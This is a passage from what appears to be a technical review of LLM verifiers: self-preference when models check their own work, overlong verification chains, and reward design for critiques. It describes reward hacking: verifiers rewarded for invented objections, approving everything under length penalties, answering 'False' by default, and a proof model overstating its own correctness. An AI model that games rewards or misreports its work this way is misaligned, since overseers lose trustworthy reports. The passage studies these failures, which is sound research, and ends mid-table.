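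The patch's style can't explain the effect, which appears when only the patch's position changes. But the effect was strongest when the model had written the patch, so position and authorship seem to reinforce each other. Khullar and colleagues point out that developers who test a monitor on a fixed set of other models' outputs will therefore overestimate how well it checks its own outputs.

The same thing happens with mathematical steps. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models corrected someone else's mistake but often missed the identical mistake in their own output, including mistakes in solutions from PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions with a human label on every step. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced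 it by 89.3%. The models could evidently find many of the mistakes they had missed.

A verifier that receives the solution in a new conversation avoids this problem. The verifiers in *Verification Mirage* received solutions this way and still favoured their own mistakes, so a new conversation is an easy precaution but not a complete remedy.

### When an unrelated verifier is worth using

Lu and colleagues advise developers to choose verifiers whose solutions differ from the solver's, and to avoid having strong reasoning models check themselves. But the best available verifier is often the solver itself or a closely related model. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that models that solved more problems from the MATH set were also better at picking the correct one of two solutions (a correlation of 0.795 across eleven models). Their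 best solver, Qwen2.5-72B, also had the highest rate of choosing its own solution when that solution was wrong and the other was right, at 86%. That figure has no baseline of the kind Roytburg and colleagues used, so some of it probably reflects hard problems rather than self-preference.

The gain formula gives a limit on how much weaker an unrelated verifier can be and still be worth using. Suppose the earlier solver with 60% accuracy, when it acts as a verifier, accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of other models' mistakes. If it favoured its own mistakes as much as the verifiers in the medical study did, it would accept between 37% and 68% of them, and its gain would fall from 27 points to between 19 and 6. An unrelated verifier that also accepts 90% of correct answers would be the better choice if it accepted fewer than 37% of the solver's mistakes at the low end of that range, or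 fewer than 68% at the high end.

Some verifiers miss many errors even when they come from a different model family than the solver. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), Mistral-7B accepted about 71% of wrong plans. Other families in the same experiments had different weaknesses, so one family's error rates are a poor guide to another's.

A developer can use more than one verifier. Suppose the solver accepts 90% of its correct answers and 37% of its mistakes, while a weaker, unrelated model accepts 80% and 40%. Used alone, they would raise accuracy by about 19 and 15 points. If their mistakes were independent, requiring an answer to pass both would raise accuracy by about 28 points, but would take roughly two attempts per accepted answer. Real mistakes are not independent, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more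 alike as the models improve. The benefit of a second family may therefore shrink over time.

Another option is to change how the model checks answers. Jin and colleagues had the same model solve the question again, turn the difference between the two answers into a specific question about the image, and answer that question without seeing either earlier answer. The model kept its approval only if this observation supported the original answer. This lowered the share of wrong answers accepted to 39.5% and raised balanced accuracy from about 56% to 61%. When a model revised its answers over five rounds using its own verdicts, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary self-verification, because the model kept approving its mistakes, but stayed at 41.3% with the new check.

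For step 3 of the shirt solution, the equivalent would be to ask for 0.8 × 48 without mentioning the proposed price. A verifier that always adds 20% to 40 when it solves the problem could still work out that the product is 38.40, not 40.

Lu and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate the gain from a single round of verification, without resampling. A developer can therefore compare a related verifier with an unrelated one using only a sample of the solver's solutions with known answers. For a step verifier, each step in the sample would need a label, not just the final answer.

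## What goes wrong when a verification chain runs too long?

A verifier that is good at mathematics and unrelated to the solver can still fail because it doesn't stop reasoning. Its verification chain is everything it writes before its verdict, and a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens about a ten-line solution. Overthinking begins when further text no longer improves the judgement or starts to make it worse. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) propose in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* that a model overthinks once the gain from more reasoning falls below a chosen minimum. They studied solvers, and most research on overthinking is also about solvers. The best evidence on step verifiers comes from Khalifa and colleagues, who found that reasoning models not trained as verifiers often wrote chains that never ended.

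### How long chains fail

A verifier that reaches its token limit before giving a verdict leaves the developer without one. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models graded answers against a reference, and when the limit was ten tokens, models that always think first used all ten before giving a verdict. On harder questions, chains also reach much larger limits. When the model in *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) answered a set of decision questions with up to 4,096 tokens of thinking, 11 of its 12 errors came from chains that the limit had cut off.

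Some chains reach the limit because the model repeats itself. In an example from Khalifa and colleagues, QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from 2024, checks a solution that should add up f(−2), f(−1) and f(0) for f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2). According to the chain, the solution claims that x = −2 makes the denominator zero. One subtraction would have exposed the mistake, since the denominator is −4. Instead, the model loses track of the problem and keeps repeating the same garbled version of it.

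A verifier can also start solving the problem when it should be checking the solution. In another of their examples, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, R1-Qwen-14B, checks a 16-step solution for the value of

$$1+\cfrac{1}{1+\cfrac{2}{1+\cfrac{1}{1+\cfrac{2}{1+\cdots}}}}$$

The model finds that step 6 multiplies out an equation incorrectly and concludes that the solution is flawed from there on. That is enough for a verdict, but the model goes on to calculate the value itself. Its equation gives √2, about 1.414, while its numerical calculation gives about 2.414. It then tries to reconcile the two and keeps returning to the same equation. The right value is √2, and 2.414 is the value of the part below the first fraction line, which the model apparently computed by mistake. Neither number affects whether step 6 is wrong. The prompt may have encouraged the extra work, because it asked for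 a critique of every step and didn't tell the model to stop at the first error.

A judge that solves the problem again can also reach a wrong verdict by doing so. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined judges of whole answers, including answers to visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids. When a judge rejected a correct answer to one of these puzzles, it had typically inferred a slightly wrong rule itself and argued from that.

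Finally, a verifier can change its provisional verdict. When checking step 3 of the shirt solution, which claims that 40 / 0.8 = 48, it might calculate that 0.8 × 48 is 38.4 and lean towards "incorrect", then write, "Wait, 48 is exactly 20% more than 40," and lean towards "correct". If it keeps alternating, its final verdict depends on where the chain ends.

### ThinkPRM's chains before and after training

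Khalifa and colleagues first tested reasoning models as verifiers without any training. On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, R1-Qwen-14B's accurate chains mostly had fewer than 3,000 tokens. Its inaccurate chains were spread over all lengths, with a sharp spike between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens, just under the 8,192-token limit.

They then had QwQ-32B-Preview verify solutions that had human step labels, and kept 1,000 of the verifications. Each had to give a readable verdict on every step, match all the human labels, and contain at most 4,096 tokens. (The next section discusses how filtering by labels affects the critiques.) They also deleted everything after the last verdict, so the training examples never showed a verifier reconsidering after that point. The average example had 1,037 tokens and the longest 3,669.

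After training on these examples, R1-Qwen-14B wrote chains of about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and its accuracy rose. The table gives results for four models before and after training. A verdict counts as unreadable if the chain loops, runs out of tokens or puts its answer in the wrong format.

| Model | OlympiadBench: F1 | OlympiadBench: unreadable | Omni-MATH: F1 | Omni-MATH: unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
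| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 → 76.3 | 51.4% → 1.4% | 5.4 → 75.7 | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 44.8 → 73.4 | 18.2% → 1.1% | 45.7 → 74.0 | 20.9% → 1.4% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 72.8 → 87.3 | 13.3% → 2.3% | 67.8 → 85.7 | 18.6% → 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 → 73.1 | 7.9% → 15.1% | 55.5 → 73.2 | 10.9% → 7.9% |

Training did more than make the verdicts readable. Before training, R1-Qwen-1.5B gave a readable verdict on almost half of the solutions but scored 5.0, compared with the 39.1 expected from guessing, so many of its readable verdicts must have been wrong too. For R1-Qwen-14B on OlympiadBench, unreadable verdicts fell by 11 points and F1 rose by 14.5. Much of that gain could come from chains that now finish, but the paper doesn't separate this effect from that of more accurate verdicts.

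QwQ-32B-Preview is the exception, as its average share of unreadable verdicts rose from 9.4% to 11.5% after training. The share nearly doubled on OlympiadBench but fell on Omni-MATH. The average increase is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 3.2% instead of 10.9% for what appears to be the same untrained model on Omni-MATH. Khalifa and colleagues blame their training method, which adjusted only a small set of added weights because they lacked the computing power to retrain the whole model. F1 still rose by about 20 points, so the model's readable verdicts must have improved.

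The wording of the prompt also affects both F1 and the rate of unreadable verdicts, and one can improve while the other gets worse. On OlympiadBench, the untrained R1-Qwen-14B had a higher F1 when asked for the index of the first wrong step than when asked for a plain yes or no (77.7 against 72.8), but it also gave more unreadable verdicts (17.0% against 13.3%). QwQ-32B-Preview gave its fewest unreadable verdicts on OlympiadBench (6.4%) when it had to label every step, but its F1 there was also its lowest (40.1).

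### Does length cause the errors?

Part of the spike near the limit comes from chains that are cut off before they reach a verdict and so can't be accurate. The rest could reflect difficulty, because hard solutions take longer to check and are also easier to misjudge. The spike therefore doesn't prove that long chains make verifiers worse.

A made-up example shows how comparing the accuracy of short and long chains can mislead. Suppose a verifier judges 90% of easy solutions correctly after 1,000 tokens and 92% after 4,000. On hard solutions, it judges 50% correctly after 1,000 tokens and 65% after 4,000. If it spends 1,000 tokens on each easy solution and 4,000 on each hard one, its short chains will be right 90% of the time and its long ones only 65%. Long chains will look harmful even though extra length improves accuracy on both kinds of solution.

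Models also write more when the input is flawed. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), o3-mini's answers to problems with a faulty premise were 3.9 times as long as its answers to normal problems, and DeepSeek-R1's were 2.7 times as long. A verifier may well also write more when the solution it checks is flawed.

Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing chains on similar inputs. *RPCBench* (2026) tested critics that had to spot a false premise in a request for recommendations, and controlled for the model, the type of error and the input length. The critics detected more errors as their reasoning grew longer, until the gain levelled off, but the quality of their critiques peaked at middling lengths and then declined. A critic that reasons at great length may still notice an error but explain it less well. However, these controls can't capture everything that makes a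 request hard. The study also measured the penalty for long reasoning as the gap between the longest tenth of the chains and the best of the middle groups, and picking the best group after seeing the results exaggerates that gap.

A cleaner test is to have the same verifier reason for longer about the same solutions. Khalifa and colleagues did this on 200 problems from Omni-MATH. When a chain ended, they added a phrase such as "Let me double check" and let the verifier continue, for up to four rounds in all. They changed the phrase each time because a repeated phrase made the model repeat itself. The trained verifier's F1 improved with more tokens, and the verifier beat a score-only model of the same size by 15 points. The untrained model's F1 dropped after 16,000 tokens.

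Other verifiers have gained from longer reasoning. *Heimdall* (2025) trained a verifier with reinforcement learning to check whole solutions to competition problems, and the verifier's accuracy rose with the length of its chains. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a higher effort setting made open models more accurate on a sample of 400 proofs and more consistent in their verdicts from run to run.

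More reasoning doesn't always make a model a better grader. Grayzel raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens per proof, which quadrupled the cost, but its agreement with human graders stayed at 84.0%. On another sample, gpt-oss-120b's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at its extra-high setting. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.4 improved with a little reasoning and hardly at all with more. Its smallest version, GPT-5.4 Nano, did slightly worse with a little reasoning than with none. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), more effort didn't change the scores that judges gave, but it made them steadier. With more effort, the spread of GPT-5.6 Luna's scores for the same answer fell by half.

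Both findings of Khalifa and colleagues can therefore be true. Extra length helps when the verifier uses it to check something new and still reaches a verdict, as the trained ThinkPRM usually did, but hurts when the verifier repeats itself or runs out of tokens. When a verifier sets its own chain length, its longest chains come mostly from hard solutions and cases where it got stuck, so they will look worse than chains that were deliberately extended.

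According to *Know When to Stop* (2026), solvers' wrong chains also contained more repeated calculation and self-contradiction than right chains of the same length. Developers could find bad chains by looking for these signs instead of using length alone.

### Do late changes repair the verdict or spoil it?

The test described earlier, which cuts a critique short at successive points to find when the verdict settles, also shows each time the verdict flips. For the shirt solution, the probability of "correct" might be 0.7 after the verifier restates step 3, 0.1 after it calculates 0.8 × 48, and 0.6 after it notices that 48 is 20% more than 40. The provisional verdict flips twice, first from wrong to right and then back to wrong.

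A limited search found no study that counts such flips inside a step verifier's chain, but several papers use the method on solvers. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), the answer never changed in many chains, and a large share of the tokens came after the last change. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared successive answers within a chain and found that a solver's final accuracy depended mainly on whether its first answer was right.

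Most rechecking changes nothing either. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, used GPT-5 to label the steps in which four solvers reflected on their own work. These steps often made up a third or more of the chain. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed an earlier result, and the solvers reflected most on the easiest of the four problem sets. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, used another model to rate a solver's chains and classified more than 80% as overthinking. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the chains repeatedly verified something that was already right. The rating model decided what counted as unnecessarily long, so these figures are less reliable than the counts of changed answers.

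Reinforcement learning may teach models this habit. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* that a solver's successful attempts at a problem repeated the answer more often than its failed attempts at the same problem. The training method gives each attempt a single reward, so it also reinforces the needless repetition after the answer. A verifier rewarded for correct verdicts could pick up the same habit.

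Even rare changes can matter if most are in the same direction. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which only wastes tokens, from harmful overthinking, in which a solver reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one. Reducing verbose overthinking did not reduce harmful overthinking.

This definition of harm doesn't work well for verifiers. A solver seldom reaches the right answer by chance, but a verifier has only two possible verdicts, so any chain that changes its verdict must have been right at some point. The shirt example would count as harmful because the verifier had the right verdict after its second paragraph and the wrong one at the end. But its first verdict was also wrong, so the chain did no net harm. A fairer count would compare the first verdict with the last, separately for flawed and flawless solutions.

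Grayzel's comparison of effort settings comes closest to such a count. Ten of Gemini's 200 verdicts differed between the short and long settings, but its agreement with the human graders stayed the same, so five must have changed for the better and five for the worse. These were separate runs on whole proofs, so the comparison doesn't show how often a verdict flips within one chain.

Stopping a solver early also shows whether the rest of its reasoning would have helped or hurt accuracy overall. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, stopped a chain when the solver was very confident in a trial answer. Chains became 19% to 80% shorter on average, and accuracy rose by 0.3% to 5%, so the later text had spoiled slightly more answers than it corrected. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), a classifier trained on the solver's internal activations decided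 when to stop. At the setting that stopped chains earliest, the solver kept only 89% of its full accuracy, so the later text had corrected more answers than it spoiled.

Spotting the harmful cases in advance is hard. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) built an alarm for chains that were right within the first 2,048 tokens but wrong at the end. In one reported result, the alarm caught none of them, but the test had only two such chains per model.

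### What each remedy costs in missed errors

Shortening a verifier's chains is risky because verifiers miss many errors by doing too little work. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* found that when Qwen3-8B approved a flawed step on ProcessBench, it often repeated the wrong calculation instead of redoing it. Similarly, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that in 89% to 100% of wrong approvals on grid puzzles, the judge adopted the solver's rule and followed its worked examples without testing the rule on the remaining grid.

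Training on short, filtered chains has produced the best results so far, but Khalifa and colleagues report only F1, so its effect on missed errors is unknown. If their F1 is the harmonic mean that ProcessBench uses, a score of 87.3 means that the trained R1-Qwen-14B accepted at most 23% of the flawed solutions. The limit for the untrained model is 43%, so training may have reduced missed errors a lot or not at all. The filter could do harm, because it discards every verification longer than 4,096 tokens, probably including those of the subtlest errors. The trained verifier sometimes wrote chains longer than any in its training data, so it evidently didn't learn a fixed length.

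A length penalty during training is riskier. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes the usual reward for solvers:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \gamma\,\ell & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\ell$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ a small constant. Simple penalties of this kind often lower accuracy, partly because they take no account of how hard the problem is. For a verifier, the reward could also encourage missed errors. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.00002, a thorough check takes 4,000 tokens and is always right, and a careless approval takes 500. The thorough check earns 0.92. The careless approval earns 0.99 when the solution is correct and nothing when it is flawed. If fewer than about 7% of the solutions are flawed, the verifier earns more by approving everything.

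*Solve-Detect-Verify* (2025) trains a verifier called FlexiVe to be brief when the solution has no error and to write a longer analysis when it has one, instead of applying a single length penalty. Whether a new solution has an error isn't known in advance, so FlexiVe first runs several quick checks and accepts their result if enough of them agree. Otherwise it runs one or more slow checks. This saves tokens on clear cases, but if the quick checks all miss the same error, they agree and the slow check never runs. The quick runs of gpt-oss-20b in *Hard2Verify* tended to miss the same errors.

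A developer who sets a hard token limit needs a rule for the chains it cuts off. If the developer treats them as rejections, the limit causes no missed errors but more false alarms. If the developer forces a verdict, as Khalifa and colleagues do when they score solutions, the outcome depends on how far the verifier got. In *LLM-as-Jev*, three chains were stuck in a loop when they reached the limit, and the forced answers were all correct. But a verifier that checks steps in order and runs out of tokens at step 6 hasn't reached an error in step 9, so a forced verdict will probably be "correct".

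Stopping early by confidence has the same weakness. Most steps are correct, so a verifier may be biased towards approval from the start, and its provisional verdict can be stable and confident before it has checked anything. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) describes a method for solvers that adds a helpful condition. It considers stopping only when the latest reasoning repeats what came before, and then tests whether the trial answer is stable and confident. It also has a fallback for chains that keep repeating themselves without passing the test. A verifier would still need to examine every step before stopping with an approval.

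When a verifier's chain ends early, its verdict may be right but lack the critique needed to support it. A solver can similarly give a correct answer without enough reasoning to derive it, so *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has a language model judge whether the reasoning left after stopping justifies the answer.

A gentler method removes only the redundant rechecks. Long and colleagues keep a record of past rechecks, and when a solver begins a new one, they look up how often similar ones found a mistake. If they rarely did, a short inserted message tells the solver to move on. This saved up to 20.3% of tokens with about the same accuracy. Applied to a verifier, the method should skip only repeated checks of the verifier's own calculations. A first check of the solver's step may look like a routine recheck, and if the solver is usually right, the method would skip it because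 similar checks rarely found a mistake.

A verifier can stop most safely when it rejects a step, because one wrong step is enough to reject a solution. Once it has shown that 0.8 × 48 is 38.4, reading further can't make step 3 right. The prompt that Khalifa and colleagues used to generate their training data includes a rule to stop at that point, which would have stopped R1-Qwen-14B before it searched for the value of the continued fraction. Stopping at a rejection can't cause a verifier to accept a wrong solution, but it leaves later steps unchecked and gives the verifier no chance to correct a false alarm.

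## Does training on verdicts alone produce bad critiques?

A program can check a verdict against a stored label, but a person or a capable model has to read a critique to find out whether its objections are true. Developers therefore often train verifiers on their verdicts alone. This can make the verdicts more accurate, but when the verdict is right, a false critique gets the same reward as a true one. In the most direct measurement, models that compare two answers gave worse reasons after training on verdicts alone. Most of the evidence comes from such judges and from verifiers of whole proofs, not from step verifiers.

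### How an invented error earns full marks

Shao and colleagues faced this problem when they trained DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. The verifier reads a whole proof, lists the issues it finds and gives the proof a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof gets 0. Mathematical experts had scored the training proofs on the same scale. If the experts gave a proof the score $s$ and the verifier gives it $s'$, the verifier earns

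$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

as long as its reply has the required format.

Suppose the experts scored a proof 0 because step 4 divides by a number that may be zero. One verifier identifies that flaw and gives the proof 0. Another misses it, marks a correct calculation in step 2 as wrong, and also gives the proof 0. Both get a reward of 1 because their scores match the experts', so reinforcement learning strengthens the false objection as much as the correct one.

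The verifier doesn't have the same opportunity with a sound proof. It earns the full reward only if it gives the proof a score of 1. If it invents a minor error and lowers its score to match, it earns 0.5, and if it calls the error fatal, it earns nothing. But it can still earn the full reward if it praises the proof for false reasons, or if it lists an invented error and then contradicts itself by giving a score of 1.

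The formula also favours inventing an error when the verifier suspects a proof is wrong but can't find the flaw. Suppose the experts scored 70% of similar-looking proofs as 0 and 30% as 1. Rejecting them all earns 0.7 on average, compared with 0.3 for approving them all. Each rejection needs an objection, but the reward is the same whether or not the objection is correct.

### Multiplying the reward by a grade for the critique

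To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts grade a set of critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a model on the grades. This model is a meta-verifier, which checks whether the problems named in a critique exist and whether they justify the verdict. Its grade multiplies the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The meta-verifier's instructions are to grade a critique 0 if all its objections are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. A critique with valid objections also gets 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or its score doesn't match the objections. Otherwise it gets 1. The verifier that invented an error in step 2 now earns 1 × 0 = 0. If the researchers had added the grade instead of multiplying by it, that verifier would still have earned the points for its verdict.

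Kong and colleagues trained their proof verifier with a milder reward. A grader model compared each critique with the experts' annotations and gave the same credits as in VerifierBench. The table shows what four critiques of the flawed proof would earn under each reward if the graders made no mistakes.

| Critique | Verdict only | Shao and colleagues | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the flaw in step 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
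| Names it and invents a minor one in step 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Only invents an error in step 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Finds no error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stricter reward may lead the verifier to approve proofs that are probably wrong. When it can't find a flaw in one of the suspicious proofs, rejecting the proof earns nothing if the meta-verifier catches every invented objection, while approving it still earns 0.3 on average. The meta-verifier can't discourage this, because it is instructed to treat a critique that reports no errors as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors. Under Kong and colleagues' reward, rejecting such a proof with an invented objection earns 0.35 on average, which is still slightly better than approving it.

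In the experiment, the critiques' average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, and the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. A large shift towards approval is therefore unlikely, although a drop in false alarms could have offset a similar rise in missed errors.

The share of imperfect critiques fell from 30% to 8% if each of them scored 0.5, or from 15% to 4% if each scored 0. These are shares of all critiques, including those that report no error, which get full marks almost automatically. If half of the critiques reported no error and all of those scored 1, the critiques that did report an error averaged 0.70 before the repair and 0.92 after it.

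The meta-verifier gave these grades, and the verifier had trained to earn high grades from it, so some of the improvement could come from objections that the meta-verifier accepts but an expert wouldn't. The final verifier also trained on grading critiques, which may have taught it which critiques the meta-verifier grades highly. New expert grades of critiques from before and after the repair would show how much the critiques improved.

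Even a perfect meta-verifier would enforce only part of what makes a critique good. It checks that objections are sound and that the score is consistent with them. Its instructions exclude praise for the proof from this check, so an approval can rest on false claims. It also can't check whether an objection is faithful, because it has access only to the text.

### Rewarding a model for admitting its own errors

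Shao and colleagues found a related fault in the model that writes the proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. A reward for the proof alone does nothing to correct this, since the assessment doesn't affect it. They therefore rewarded the assessment too:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \left(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}\right).$$

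Here $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how close the model's own score is to $R_Y$, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is a grade for the written assessment. The table lists the rewards given by the formula.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No errors, score 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Names the real errors, score 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | No errors, score 1 | 0.50 |
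| 0.5 | Names the real gaps, score 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | Invents a fatal error, score 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | No errors, score 1 | 1.00 |

The model always gets a higher reward for admitting an error than for hiding it, and a much higher reward for fixing it than for admitting it. This gives it an incentive to look for flaws in its proof while it can still fix them.

The training measures honesty by agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses an error, a model that calls the flawed proof complete earns the full 1.00, and a model that points out the error loses 0.24. The training therefore encourages the model to admit only the errors that the verifier would find.

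On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model wrote proofs in 32 parallel attempts per problem. The proofs it scored highest were clearly better than its average proof, but the verifier again measured their quality. Shao and colleagues also report that the model typically identified the genuine flaws in its proofs of contest problems that it failed to solve fully. This is stronger evidence because human experts marked the contest proofs, but it doesn't separate the effect of the self-assessment reward from that of the rest of the training.

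### Critiques that survive because their labels match

Supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples, has a milder form of the same problem. Many developers have a model write a large number of verifications and keep those whose verdicts match known labels. A critique with the right verdict but a false reason passes this filter, so the verifier learns to imitate it.

Khalifa and colleagues built ThinkPRM's training set this way. They checked the critiques only against the human label on each step, and they acknowledge in a footnote that "Spurious chains may still exist." In one example, the trained verifier correctly approves all four steps of a solution for the surface area of a block with a small cube cut from one corner. It then writes that cutting a solid can sometimes change its surface area, but dismisses the doubt with "in this case, it seems to hold up." A filter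 based on labels would accept this chain even though it never recounts the faces to settle the doubt.

A stricter label removes more bad critiques. Khalifa and colleagues compared their strict filter with a looser one that checked only the last step's verdict against the correctness of the final answer. For the shirt solution, a verification that wrongly rejects step 1 and then rejects step 3 passes the looser filter but fails the stricter one. The looser filter kept 128,000 verifications and the stricter one kept 65,000. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained on the smaller set was clearly better at guiding a solver through MATH problems than one trained on the larger set. However, both filters keep a verification that approves steps 1 and 2 and rejects step 3 for the false reason that "40 / 0.8 is 32".

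Matching the step labels is also weak evidence that an approval is well reasoned. In a flawless solution, every label is "correct", so a verifier can match them all by restating each step and approving it. The training set can therefore teach the verifier to approve steps without checking them, which later lets wrong steps through. Rahman and colleagues' filter has the same weakness, because it keeps a verification whose step verdicts match a majority vote. As an alternative, they had a model critique each verification and merge the corrections into a new version, so the reasons get at least some scrutiny.

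Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CRITIQUE TO VERIFY*, measured how many bad critiques a filter based on verdicts lets through. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a problem, a reference solution and another model's attempt, and had it write a step-by-step critique that ended in a true-or-false verdict on the answer. They kept the critiques with right verdicts and checked two samples of 30 by hand. The content was accurate in 80.0% of one sample and 76.7% of the other, so six critiques in the first and seven in the second were faulty. Because the samples are small, the true share of faulty critiques could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%, but the observed share is similar to the share of bad analyses that Tang and colleagues found among right verdicts.

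The prompt told the model to judge the attempt by the reference solution but not to mention it, so the critiques are unfaithful by design, since they leave out what decided the verdict. In one, the critic corrects an answer of 65 to 56 and gives a formula for it, as if it had worked this out itself. A verifier trained on such examples has no reference solution in use. It may learn to do the calculation, or only to state a corrected number confidently. The samples can't show which, because the readers checked the training critiques, not those of the trained verifier.

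### What verdict-only rewards do to the reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* provides the most direct evidence that critiques get worse under a verdict-only reward. Its judges compared two answers from HelpSteer3 and listed their reasons before choosing. One language model split the human raters' explanations into separate points, and another counted how many of these points the judge's reasons matched.

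Before training, the judge recovered 25.1% of the points that human annotators had made. After training with a reward only for the right choice, it recovered 21.1%. The share fell further, from 23.9% to 16.8%, on a set of 207 creative-writing comparisons that different people had annotated. A low share doesn't prove that the judge's other reasons are false.

The reasons did become emptier, though. The share that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% before training to 62.0% after verdict-only training. The judge also cited specific evidence less often and more often made vague claims, such as that a program had a logical error, without saying where. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* suggests that careful checking adds little to the reward, so training replaces it with cues that take less work to use. Chen and colleagues saw a related decline in local verdicts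 when they rewarded only a judge's overall preference.

In mathematics, rewarding only the verdict can damage the text of the critique. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes a verifier of written proofs that began to repeat phrases, interrupt itself and give abrupt verdicts with little justification. Some of these verdicts were right, so the broken text still earned rewards, and the model often collapsed soon afterwards. Training stayed stable for more than 300 steps once a second model cancelled the reward for any critique with these faults. The second model was told not to reassess the mathematics, so a fluent critique with an invented error could still earn the full reward.

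A verifier can also learn to give the same verdict regardless of the solution. Yang and colleagues first trained their verifier to imitate the filtered critiques, then rewarded it for right verdicts. When about 75% of the solutions in this second stage were wrong, the verifier quickly learned to answer "False" almost every time, which earned it an average reward of 0.75 whatever its critiques contained. Using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this. Step verifiers run the opposite risk, because most steps are correct and approving them all earns most of the reward.

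### Rewarding particular reasons

A developer who has human reasons as well as human verdicts can reward a verifier for matching them. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and the reward for them is

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{1}(k),$$

where $|R_h|$ is the number of human reasons, $\mathbb{1}(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them, and $P@k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the matches come third and fifth instead, it is (1/3 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.18. This reward is then multiplied by 1 if the judge chose the right answer and by 0 if it didn't.

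With the combined reward, the judge recovered 37.2% of the human points, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. A different model scored the judge's reasons in this test than in training, so the improvement can't have come only from the judge learning what the training model rewarded. On the creative-writing set, however, the combined reward did little more than prevent the decline. The judge recovered only 25.3% of the human points there, barely more than before training.

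The formula adds up credit only at the positions of matching reasons, so a false reason placed after the last match doesn't lower the reward. A step verifier could name the real flaw in step 4, add three invented ones after it, and still earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier would halve the reward for the same critique.

*SciGen-Verifier* (2026), which checks scientific images, also uses a checklist to reward reasoning. Its reward combines the share of checklist points that the verifier's reasoning addresses with a reward for the verdict. The checklist has more weight early in training, and the verdict gains weight as the verifier's accuracy improves. This makes sense if the checklist mainly helps a weak verifier start learning. But if verdict-only rewards make good reasoning worse, as they did for the judges of answer pairs, the same problem could appear late in training.

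Other rewards don't rely on an exact list. The grader in *R-Align* (2026) reads a human expert's explanation and checks whether the judge found the factors that decided the expert's choice, ignoring generic comments. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains critics of open-ended writing and compares three rewards. The first grades the critique by itself, on criteria such as specificity and accuracy. The second measures only whether the revised text is better than the original, so a critic can earn credit for an improvement that the reviser would have made anyway. The third grades the critique and revision together, giving credit if the reviser followed the advice and the targeted weakness improved.

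*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) replaces written reasons with boxes that a program can check. Its verifier marks each fault it finds in an image with a box, which the program can compare with the correct location. A step verifier could similarly report the number of the first wrong step and the corrected value. For the shirt solution, it would report step 3 and the value 50, and no grader model would be needed. Many errors in proofs, such as a missing case, have no corrected value, but a program could still check the step number.

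### Do better critiques lead to better verdicts?

The table compares training with and without a reward for the critique.

| Study and model | Measure | Verdict reward only | Critique reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
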